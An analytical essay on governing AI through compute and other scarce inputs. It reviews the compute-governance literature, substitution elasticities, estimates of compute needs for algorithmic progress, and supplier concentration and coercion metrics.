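# Governing AI capability through the scarce inputs it depends on

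## What it means to govern a technology through its inputs

Governments regulate most technologies at the point of use. They set rules for selling a drug or driving a car, and punish people who break them. For a few technologies, they also regulate the inputs. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts certain chemicals that could be used to make weapons, and governments control the sale of nuclear materials. In both cases, misuse could do such severe harm that punishing it afterwards seems inadequate.

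Some researchers propose governing artificial intelligence in the same way, through the computing power, or "compute", that it depends on. The fullest statement of this proposal, called compute governance, is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), written by nineteen researchers from universities, research institutes and the AI company OpenAI. They expect rules on the use of AI to matter but doubt that such rules are enough. A finished AI model is a file that people can copy or steal, and one copy runs on so little hardware that no regulator could find every machine running it. Some harms also don't depend on how widely a model is deployed, since one user with one copy might design a pathogen. They therefore propose governing an input that developers need before the model exists.

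Whether that works depends on how the input relates to everything else that goes into the technology, and economists have a vocabulary for this.

### Complements and substitutes

A baker with fifty kilos of flour and no yeast cannot make a loaf that rises. Flour and yeast are complements, which means that each makes the other more productive, and a lot of one produces little without enough of the other. Fresh yeast and dried yeast are substitutes because either does the job, so when the price of one goes up, people buy more of the other. Most pairs of inputs fall in between. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is near zero when it can hardly do so and above one when it can do so fairly easily.

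Suppose that a single shop sells all the yeast in town, and its owner wants a say in who bakes. Yeast may be scarce, meaning that people want more of it than there is at the going price. It may also be necessary, because no bread rises without it, and it may be sold by few people. These properties are easy to confuse, but none implies the others. Flour is necessary too, but every grocer stocks it. Good bakers can be scarce without all working for one employer, and a single firm might own the patent on a dough improver that nobody needs. The owner has power over the town's bread only if yeast is both necessary and sold only by her. If yeast is also scarce, she can use that power without losing sales, because other customers are waiting to buy what she refuses to sell to one.

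A control point is a place in a supply chain where a few actors can grant, refuse or observe access to an input that others need. The only shop selling yeast would be a control point for about a fortnight, because flour and water left on a kitchen counter for a week or two will grow a sourdough starter, which raises bread perfectly well. Once one household has a starter, it can give half to a neighbour and feed the rest back to full size.

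### The inputs to AI

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns a question into an answer. To train the model, a computer repeatedly runs examples through it, measures the errors and adjusts the weights. Running the finished model is called inference. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can do inference without repeating the training. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called "open-weight" models.

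"Compute" covers both the specialised chips and the operations they perform. Operations are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to an international scientific assessment cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak rate of a leading AI chip of 2023, would need about 3,200 years to do that many. Twenty thousand such chips would need 58 days if they all ran at full speed, which in practice they never do.

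That assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), sets out what developers need at each stage. More than a hundred experts helped to write it. The table combines the report's account with that of Sastry and colleagues.

| Input | In training | In inference |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Performs the operations that set the weights; a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months | Runs the model on each request; perhaps a few dozen chips for one copy, thousands for a popular service |
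| Data | Supplies the examples from which the model learns | Supplies the user's request and any documents the system looks up |
| Algorithms | Fix the model's design and the way training adjusts the weights; better ones need less compute for the same capability | Cut the cost of each answer; connect the model to tools such as a web browser |
| Skilled people | Invent the methods, prepare and label data, manage the run | Keep the service working and correct its faults |
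| Electricity | Powers and cools the chips for the length of the run | Powers and cools them for as long as people use the model |

These inputs are complements, since each is of little use without the others, but more of one can partly make up for less of another. Sastry and colleagues warn that handing out compute achieves little where nobody has the skill to use it. They also note that the researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind most current models, had about as much data and compute as others before them, so a good idea partly substituted for more chips. Electricity has its own row because its suppliers are different from the suppliers of chips. According to the same paper, a cluster of 20,000 leading chips drew more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

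How compute is split between training and inference matters for control. A training run uses far more compute than any single answer, but models produce very many answers. Amazon's cloud business estimated in the years before 2022 that inference made up 90% of its AI workload. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier capability gains came mostly from bigger training runs, while recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after the main training run and letting them work longer on each problem when they are used. All of these methods require compute, but a rule that counts only the operations in the initial run would miss a growing part of it.

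### The argument as a chain

The case for governing AI through compute, or any technology through any input, comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. The capability needs the input.
2. Few actors control the supply of the input.
3. Those actors can see who uses it, and can refuse them.
4. Those whom they refuse cannot soon do without it.

Therefore control of the input is control of the capability.

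Each premise can fail while the others hold, and the following sections test them in turn.

A capability may need little of the input used to govern it. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) puts that at about a hundredth of the compute used to train models like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A dangerous specialised model trained with that little compute would be hard to stop by monitoring compute, and a rule strict enough to catch it would also catch many harmless models.

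An input that AI depends on may have many suppliers. Electricity is as necessary to AI as chips are, but many companies generate it, so a developer refused by one utility can buy it elsewhere.

The few suppliers of an input may be unable to see how it is used or to refuse a customer. A cloud company, which rents out chips over the internet, knows how many chip-hours each customer buys because it bills for them, but it does not automatically know what the customer computed. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is detectable, excludable (suppliers can keep particular users from having it), quantifiable and produced by a concentrated supply chain, but they also describe several of the mechanisms that would use these properties as unproven. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states more bluntly that existing policy instruments assume such controls are technically feasible without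 demonstrating it.

Those refused an input may also find a way around the restriction. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, passes on part of the stronger model's capability at a small fraction of the cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists distillation and methods for spreading a job across many sites among the reasons many AI projects now depend less on large central stocks of compute. But distillation works only if somebody has already trained the stronger model.

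That difference leads Heim and colleagues to separate absolute from relative capability. Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for any fixed level of capability, so control over that level weakens. But if more compute still produces a better model, the best models at any moment will come from the few developers with the most compute, and those developers can still be governed through it. Advocates of this argument do not always add that controlling the input governs only who reaches the frontier and how long they are alone there, and does not affect models that already exist.

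An argument that depends on four premises is weaker than it seems when each premise looks plausible. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, should give all four together about a 41% chance. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because a concentrated supply is easier to monitor and to withhold, so the premises tend to be true or false together. However, some uses of compute do not require all four premises.

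### Seeing, steering and enforcing

Sastry and colleagues distinguish three things a government could do with compute. It could gain visibility into who is building and running advanced AI, change how resources are allocated among developers and projects, or enforce rules about AI. These require very different degrees of control.

Visibility is the least intrusive approach, since even its strongest form takes away no one's access to anything. The weakest form needs no cooperation, because analysts can estimate from public information which companies and countries have large numbers of chips. The next step is a duty to report. Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations. A figure like this, above which a legal duty or prohibition applies, is called a compute threshold.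 An international register of chips would be more demanding, because makers and resellers would have to record every transfer. Monitoring what the chips compute would be the most demanding, and might require changes to the hardware to protect trade secrets and private data.

Giving someone more of an input takes much less control over its supply than withholding it. A government that wants university researchers to have more compute can buy some and hand it out, as the United States does through its National AI Research Resource. This takes a budget, but not control of the rest of the supply. To limit a developer's compute, a government must restrict sales everywhere that developer could buy it. Sastry and colleagues describe an extreme form of allocation, a "compute reserve" that would buy most or all of the leading chips that manufacturers produce and release them at a pace of its choosing.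 They do not recommend it, and list among its drawbacks higher prices and a great deal of power for whoever runs it.

When governments don't intervene, cloud companies and chip makers decide who gets compute through their prices and contracts. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that because compute is so easy to meter and withhold, its owners tend by default to keep it under their own control, and pooling is the exception.

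Enforcement can rely on visibility alone, as when a regulator learns of a forbidden training run and takes the developer to court. A stronger version requires cloud companies to withhold large amounts of compute until the customer meets a condition, such as submitting a safety audit. The strongest versions would build the rule into the chip. Sastry's group discuss chips that can connect at high speed only to a limited number of others, which would keep anyone from assembling a large cluster, and chips that stop working unless a regulator renews their licence. They label all such chip-based mechanisms highly speculative. Heim and colleagues add that allocation and enforcement are often blunt tools, because they act well upstream of the harm they are meant to prevent.

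A single company can span the whole range. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* describes cloud providers as potential securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. A record keeper needs little more than the billing system, but a verifier has to establish that the customer's declarations are true, and an enforcer has to be willing to cut off a paying customer.

Observing who has chips can tolerate more leakage than denying chips to someone. Suppose there are a million leading chips in the world and a system loses track of 5% of them. It would still provide an excellent survey of who has what. But it may be worthless as an embargo, because the missing 50,000 chips, if they all reach the embargoed party, are within the range that developers use to train a leading model. If the purpose of observing is to catch one developer who is hiding, however, the missing chips are the only ones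 that matter, and observation can tolerate little more leakage than denial.

### Whom the control is meant to bind

A defence ministry that wants to hold back a rival state, a police force worried about a terrorist group, and a treaty body that wants every developer to slow down might all try to restrict access to compute, but restrictions would serve some of these aims better than others.

To restrict a rival state, the controller has to reach chips sold abroad, and usually needs the consent of allies whose companies make part of the supply. The United States has taken this approach to China since October 2022, with chip export controls that forbid sending the listed goods abroad without a government licence. The policy is easier to adopt because the controller's own developers can carry on as before. Its main weakness is that a large state has the money, engineers and time to build its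 own industry.

A small group cannot make advanced chips or afford to train a leading model from scratch, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But it has no need to train one if it can download an open-weight model or steal a closed one. The premise that the capability requires a large amount of compute therefore fails for this group, which needs only enough to run a copy. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance does less about small deployments, especially when the weights are easy to get. Screening cloud companies' customers may still catch careless groups. To use compute to keep the capability from such a group, a government would mostly have to act on the developers who train the models the group would use.

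Some controls would bind everyone, including the controller, such as a yearly quota on chip production or the compute reserve. The supply side of the argument looks strong here, but the controller must also restrain itself, and a government that holds all the chips can grant itself an exemption whenever a rival seems to be gaining. Sastry and colleagues observe that if one company or country slows down alone, others may not follow. A rule binding all of them would solve this, but they see reason to doubt that one could span rival blocs. Their most far-reaching suggestion is chips that will not begin a very large job until several parties, perhaps several governments, have each signed for it cryptographically, which is meant to prevent any one party from deciding alone. Nuclear weapons already have locks that require more than one authorised person to open.

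These aims can also conflict. Denying chips to a rival gives it a reason to build its own supply. Critics raised this concern about the American controls soon after the controls began. If the rival succeeds, the denial fails, and so does any later plan to bind both countries through a shared supply chain.

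## Testing whether the capability depends on the input

The first premise is that the capability needs the input, which can be true to different degrees. A developer that loses 90% of its chips might lose 90% of its output or just over half, depending on how easily it can substitute other inputs for chips (the elasticity of substitution).

### The production function

A production function gives the output that a producer can get from any combination of inputs. The version with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, combines two inputs, here compute (K) and the labour of researchers (L), into output (Y):

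Y = [a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The formula raises each input to a power, takes a weighted average and undoes the power. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters relative to labour at the starting point. The lower the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), the more the scarcer input determines output. At σ = 0, the scarcer input alone determines output, just as the number of bicycles you can build depends on whichever runs out first, frames or pairs of wheels. At σ = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the expression it approaches, Y = K^a · L^(1 − a).

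Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, so output is also 1, and a control then cuts compute to 0.1. At σ = 0.5, the power r is −1, so output is the reciprocal of the average of the inputs' reciprocals. Those reciprocals are now 10 and 1, which average 5.5, so output falls to 1/5.5, or about 18% of its original level. The same cut gives quite different results at other elasticities.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output after a 90% cut in compute | Most that extra labour can restore | Labour needed to restore full output |
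|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 18% | 20% | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 32% | 100% or more | 10 times as much |
| 2 | 43% | 100% or more | 2.8 times as much |

When the elasticity of substitution is below one, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output. At 0.5, after a 90% cut in compute, an infinite supply of researchers would raise output only from 18% to 20% of its original level. Above one there is no ceiling, and at 2 a producer could lose all its compute and still keep 25% of its output. At exactly one, losing all compute stops production, but ten times the labour makes up for a 90% cut. So the fact that no AI runs without chips is very little evidence of what a 90% cut would do.

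A mild shortage is not much better as evidence, because a 10% cut leaves about 95% of output whether the elasticity is 0.5, 1 or 2. The effect of a cut also depends on the input's weight. If compute had a weight of one-tenth instead of one-half, a 90% cut at an elasticity of 0.5 would leave 53% of output. An assessor therefore needs to know the input's share of spending at the starting point as well as the elasticity, because that share equals the weight for a producer that minimizes its costs.

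The elasticity also depends on how long the producer has to adjust. A baker who runs out of yeast can't bake risen bread tomorrow, but can bake sourdough in two weeks. An AI developer that loses chips can do little in the first month except drop its least useful experiments. Over several years, it can hire people, collect better data and redesign its methods around the chips it still has. Economists therefore distinguish between short-run and long-run elasticity, and the long-run elasticity is usually higher. If a government plans to keep a control for five years, the control's effect over that period depends on the five-year elasticity, even if it seems completely successful in the first month.

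### Two answers from one dataset

AI developers use compute both to train models and to run experiments that help researchers find better methods. Better methods save compute, so a developer short of chips can try to compensate by researching them. Whether this works depends on how much compute the research needs.

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate this elasticity for leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips, but their estimate is equally relevant to a developer whose chips a government has taken away. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and the price of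 compute from cloud companies' chip rental prices.

Their method assumes that each company buys the cheapest mix of inputs that will do the job. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, such a company uses more compute per researcher, and the strength of its reaction reveals the elasticity:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + a constant

Here w is the wage, p is the price of compute, and ln is the natural logarithm. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and compute per researcher rises by 2%, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and researchers easy substitutes.

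Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, which is research compute divided by the compute of the company's training runs. They did this because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers may have to test it at close to full size, and each such test takes more compute as leading models grow. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

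An example with invented numbers shows how the same purchases can give both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, while the compute needed for a training run and a company's research compute per employee both grow a hundredfold. Measured in units of compute, relative quantity rose a hundredfold as relative price fell tenfold, so σ is 2, because 100 is 10 squared. Measured in experiments, the relative price rose tenfold, because each experiment takes a hundred times the compute at a tenth of the price. The company still runs as many experiments per researcher as before despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

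To choose between these answers, we would need to know whether the company ran larger tests because the research required them or because it could afford them, and purchase records don't show which. Whitfill and Wu note that the version with raw compute has better data, but that adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

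That comparison carries less weight because Whitfill and Wu did not measure research compute separately. They relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the almost perfect fit is no evidence in its favour. A constant error in the ratio would do no harm, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, it could distort both estimates. Whitfill and Wu say that the estimate for experiments could be badly wrong.

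They list other weaknesses: the data cover only four companies, the headcounts mix researchers with other staff, the chips each company used are partly guesswork, and some third factor may have raised both wages and the use of compute. The robustness checks are also less reassuring than they describe. The estimate for raw compute falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, on data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute another way. They call these results qualitatively similar, but an estimate below one means that adding researchers without adding compute helps only up to a limit.

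A developer with few chips could still find better methods even if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments were zero. A control that removes nine-tenths of its chips also shrinks the largest model it can train, so it can run as many experiments close to that size as it could before. But it can no longer test at the size its better-supplied rivals use.

### The compute behind particular discoveries

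Another approach is to count the compute that went into finding each individual method. Barnett (2025) did this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* for 36 methods used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, open-weight models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each method, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted the combined speed of the chips used.

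Many of the totals are small. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100, the leading chip of 2023, could do in about eleven hours at full speed. Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations. They rearrange the same arithmetic to run faster or on more chips, so researchers can check that the answer is unchanged without training a whole model. Some of these nine still need a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, which helps spread training over many chips, used the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

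Barnett then simulated caps on compute by counting how many of the methods each cap would have excluded. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have excluded about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of methods dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

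The figures record how much compute researchers used, not how much they needed. They leave out failed experiments, earlier work that a method builds on, and later tests at larger sizes, all of which would raise the requirement. But researchers with plenty of chips had no reason to economise, so they could probably have done the published experiments with less. The count also treats every method as equally important, although half of the methods might account for most of the progress or for very little of it.

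Among new methods that took more than a negligible number of operations, the number also rose about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the amount of compute a dollar buys. If that continued, the typical method of 2028 would take about 10^24 operations, and a cap set far above GPT-2's compute would begin to constrain new methods. But Barnett also found that researchers with more hardware used more operations, so part of the trend may simply reflect the hardware they had.

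### Methods that pay off only at scale

A method can take few resources to discover and still be of little use without a great deal of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, replaced its improvements with older alternatives, and measured how much more compute it needed. The improvements they tested accounted for a factor of less than ten. Other methods in the literature contributed a further factor of less than ten, which left most of the 22,000 unexplained.

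Gundlach and colleagues found much of the remainder by varying the size of the models. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. The transformer's advantage kept growing with scale. A change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data had a similar but smaller effect. When they extended these curves to 2023 levels of compute, they could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the new division of compute a factor of 3.7, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else.

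If that is right, most of the progress in methods was available only to developers who also kept adding compute. However, the largest transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million weights, while the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. The conclusion about 2023 therefore assumes that the curves hold far outside the measured range.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes compute-dependent methods from compute-independent ones. It estimates from published results that the transformer cuts compute by a factor of 20 to 50, and that mixture of experts, which activates only part of a model for each piece of text, cuts it by a factor of 7 to 11. It classes both as compute-dependent. Two methods it classes as compute-independent, a way of encoding word order and a way of keeping the numbers inside the model in a stable range, each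 cut compute by a factor of about 1.7.

Sanderson and colleagues' own experiments support the distinction less well. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million weights. Two compute-dependent methods reduced the smaller model's efficiency to 0.67 and 0.52 times that of the unmodified version, but the larger model's only to 0.93 and 0.96 times. They take this as confirmation. But neither method produced a benefit at either size, and the combined gain from three supposedly compute-independent methods fell from 3.5 times in the smaller model to 1.8 times in the larger. Every effect, good or bad, was smaller in the larger model, and it is hard to say what that means with only two sizes.

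Two formulas from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) show how much it matters whether better methods can make up for lost compute. Let C be capability, T training compute and A the quality of methods. The usual assumption is C = A · T, so methods ten times better make up for having a tenth of the compute. An extreme alternative is C = min(A, T) · T, in which better methods help only if there is enough compute to use them. Under this second formula, if A and T start equal and a control cuts T to a tenth, capability falls to a hundredth of its original level, and better methods cannot raise it.

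Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach's group conclusively refuted the simple product. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from experiments on such small models, but the direction is plausible and fits Barnett's catalogue. A developer under a strict cap could have invented the transformer, or read about it, and still got only a fraction of the benefit that a developer with thousands of chips gets.

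### When AI systems do the research

The estimates so far concern human researchers. If AI systems take over their work, the supply of research labour could grow very quickly, and other inputs would determine how much progress that labour produces. Economists have begun to model this, mostly to find out whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. If it could, freezing the supply of chips would not stop capability from growing.

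Cunningham and eight colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe a loop in which better methods produce more capable models, which then help to find better methods. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. They estimate that gaining one point requires methods about 15% better, and that finding those methods takes about 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported that its models made them four times as productive, after the models had gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated, but also that the gain per point has been increasing.

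Shortages of several inputs could stall the loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. Human labour could be the bottleneck if AI systems handle only part of the research, perhaps because they lack judgement about which ideas are worth trying. Compute could also run short, whether for experiments, for training or for running the AI researchers. In one test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer. Data could be a bottleneck too, though researchers disagree about its role. Some argue that better methods mostly help models learn more from the same data, others that most of the supposed progress in methods is really progress in data.

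None of these bottlenecks has its own number in the 15% calculation. The paper reports no public figures for what AI companies spend on running AI researchers and hardly any for what they spend on data, and it calls Whitfill and Wu's results on compute and labour inconclusive. It cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu had assumed three times as much compute for training as for research. The two sources may draw the line between research and training in different places, but a gap that wide shows how little outsiders know about how compute is split between them.

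*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides research into many complementary tasks. AI can progress by doing a larger share of the tasks (capability) or by getting more work out of each chip on the tasks it already does (efficiency). Neither is enough alone. With half the tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour would raise total research output at most sixfold at the paper's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, and only twofold at an elasticity of zero, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do more tasks but each chip does no more work, a fixed number of chips has to cover all of them.

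In the model, acceleration continues only if a measure of returns exceeds one for both capability and efficiency progress. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide ranges around both. Returns exceeded one for both in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain numbers. Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as a probability, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published estimates.

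Tadepalli's omissions matter more than the 49% for someone assessing a control on compute. The only compute in the model is the compute that runs AI researchers, and its quantity does not appear in either condition, so removing nine-tenths of those chips would delay an acceleration but not prevent it. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out compute for experiments and training, where a control seems most likely to have an effect. The elasticity of 0.61 comes from an existing model of AI and economic growth, and the simulations consider only values from 0 to 0.83. They therefore exclude the possibility that the inputs are easy substitutes, which Whitfill and Wu's figure of 2.58 would imply.

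### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor should ask what an input is necessary for before calling it necessary. Training a leading model, running a finished one and discovering a new method take amounts of compute that differ by many orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one cannot be used for another. The unit of measurement matters as much, since Whitfill and Wu's answer changed completely when they counted experiments instead of operations. An assessor who claims that an input is necessary should name the unit, explain why it is the right one, and state how much time the producer would have to adjust.

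The evidence should also come from a shortage about as severe as the one the control would cause. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would take little effort, but the answers would be hard to interpret. With equal weights on the two inputs, doubling one raises output by 33% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and few managers could tell those apart. Asking what they would achieve with a tenth of their compute separates the cases better, since output would fall to 18% of its current level in the first case and 43% in the second, but few managers have experienced such a shortage and most would have to imagine it.

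An experiment would be better still, and Cunningham and colleagues propose one in which AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. This would avoid the main problem with the existing data, that cheaper chips, larger models and higher pay all arrived together. The experiment would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour. An experiment lasting a few months would still measure only the short-run elasticity.

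People may use a lot of an input only because they have plenty of it. There is reason to suspect this when all the evidence comes from well-supplied users, or when the input was getting cheaper throughout the period, so that nobody had much reason to look for a way to do without it. Both are true of AI research over the past decade. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers found methods suited to large scale because compute kept growing, and that under a lasting shortage they would look for methods suited to small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Barnett makes the same point about the catalogue of 36 methods.

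Similar results from someone with much less of the input are also a warning sign. DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million on better chips for a Llama model that performed no better, according to Sanderson and colleagues, who add that some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. But a case like this can make compute look less necessary than it is, because DeepSeek-V3 uses transformers and mixture of experts, which other developers had already published and tested at large scale. DeepSeek's success shows that one developer could manage with less compute as long as others used more, which is weaker evidence about a control that would limit everyone.

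## Measuring who controls the supply

To test whether few actors control the supply of an input, an assessor has to count the suppliers and identify which governments can give them orders.

### When a dependence is strategic

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a formula for deciding which goods and technologies need attention from the top of a government:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

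Importance means economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so companies or single military branches give it too little weight when left to themselves. Nationalization here means the extent to which the cost or benefit falls on one nation and not equally on its rivals, not state ownership. Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Infantry platoons need machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so the externality is close to zero. Damage to the ozone layer is an important externality, but it harms rivals equally, so nationalization is close to zero.

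In Ding and Dafoe's framework, the part that concerns control is called the dependency logic. It applies when supply is concentrated enough for an adversary to cut it off, the buyer has few substitutes, and the buyer needs a continuing supply. The standard example is Chilean nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives in the First World War. An army uses up explosives for as long as it fights, whereas a country that has mastered stealth aircraft does not have to buy the technology again. Companies tend to accept more dependence than their governments would like, because a company that buys from the cheapest foreign supplier keeps the savings, while much of the harm from a cut-off would fall on its country.

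Chips meet these conditions, and Ding and Dafoe give two more reasons to call them strategic: experience and scale keep newcomers out of the industry, and better chips raise productivity in many others. These reasons can conflict. American companies had about half the world market for chip-making equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Refusing to sell this equipment to China exploits China's dependence, but it also gives European and Japanese competitors those sales and the experience that comes with them.

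An assessor can easily measure the wrong category. In 1986 the United States, worried about its defence industry, got Japan and other countries to limit machine tool exports to the US for five years. The category included standard models that many countries made, and the agreement held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were reducing American dependence on Japan. Ding and Dafoe argue that officials should have concentrated on a few kinds of machine, such as grinders for ceramics, where Japan dominated American imports.

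The framework is intended as a diagnostic aid, and its historical cases are meant to illustrate it, not prove it. It has no unit of measurement, so it cannot show whether a supplier with 70% of a market has much power or little.

### From market share to leverage

Suppose a developer buys compute from several suppliers, and one government can order some of them to stop selling to it. Those suppliers receive a share s of the developer's spending on compute. In the standard model of trade, the developer rearranges its purchases among the remaining suppliers as best it can, and its cost for the same effective amount of compute is multiplied by

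(1 − s)^(−1/(e − 1))

Here e is the elasticity of substitution between suppliers and must be above one. In the model, each supplier contributes to a sum in proportion to its share of spending, and the overall cost is that sum raised to the power −1/(e − 1). Removing suppliers with a combined share s leaves 1 − s of the sum, which multiplies the cost by (1 − s)^(−1/(e − 1)). When e is 3, this factor is one divided by the square root of 1 − s.

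| Share of spending cut off | Cost multiplied by, e = 1.78 | e = 3 | e = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 85% | 11 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 19 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 47 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 370 | 10 | 2.5 |

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) also uses this factor as the basic component of its measure of US and Chinese power over other countries. It uses 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and 6 for everything else. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI chips, so 3 is only an illustration.

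The elasticity e measures how easily one supplier of compute replaces another. An assessor also needs a second elasticity, which measures how easily other inputs, such as researchers, replace compute. Suppose a developer spends half its budget on compute and loses the suppliers behind 90% of its compute purchases, so that compute costs 3.2 times as much. The same budget then buys 52% of the original output if the second elasticity is 0.5, and 66% if it is 2. Clayton and colleagues make a similar adjustment in their full formula, which also allows for domestic substitutes and for the input's weight in the target's total spending.

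Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger stress that a supplier's power grows disproportionately as its control approaches 100%. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), their article for general readers, says that a target must accept whatever terms a supplier with 95% control demands, but that the supplier's leverage dissipates rapidly at 85%. Their formula supports a milder version of this claim. With e at 3, the cost factor falls from 4.5 to 2.6 between those two levels, and a buyer who has to pay 2.6 times as much is still under considerable pressure. On the logarithmic scale they use for power, the cost factor's contribution falls by 37%, whatever the value of e. Power rises more steeply towards 100%, but there is no threshold below which it disappears.

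The curve still matters when choosing a measure. *International Power* (2025) uses the share of the target's imports that come from the coercing country, averaged across sectors with more weight on those where buyers can't easily switch. For small shares, this closely matches the logarithm of the factor above. The two diverge for near-monopolies, because between 90% and 99% the share rises by only a tenth while the logarithm doubles. A measure based on plain shares would understate the leverage in several layers of the AI chip industry.

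The formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers can serve the new customer without raising prices. That is reasonable for a small buyer. A start-up that loses access to suppliers with 90% of the market can probably get what it needs from the other 10%. But a country that buys a quarter of the world's chips can't, because the remaining factories would need years to expand. The same market share therefore gives much more leverage over a large buyer than over a small one, at least at first. Clayton and colleagues state their assumption and describe their estimates as medium-run.

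The relevant share for a control is the total supply that one government can stop, so competing companies in one country count as a single supplier. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the best-known measure of concentration, instead adds up the squares of individual suppliers' market shares. Four companies with 25% each score 0.25, and one company with 50% alongside fifty with 1% each scores almost the same. But if one government has authority over all four companies in the first market, it can cut off the entire supply.

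### Cutting off and watching

Control over supply can also provide information. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) describe how global networks of finance and communication have come to depend on a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can use it to exclude others, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also use the hub to collect information about others, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else.

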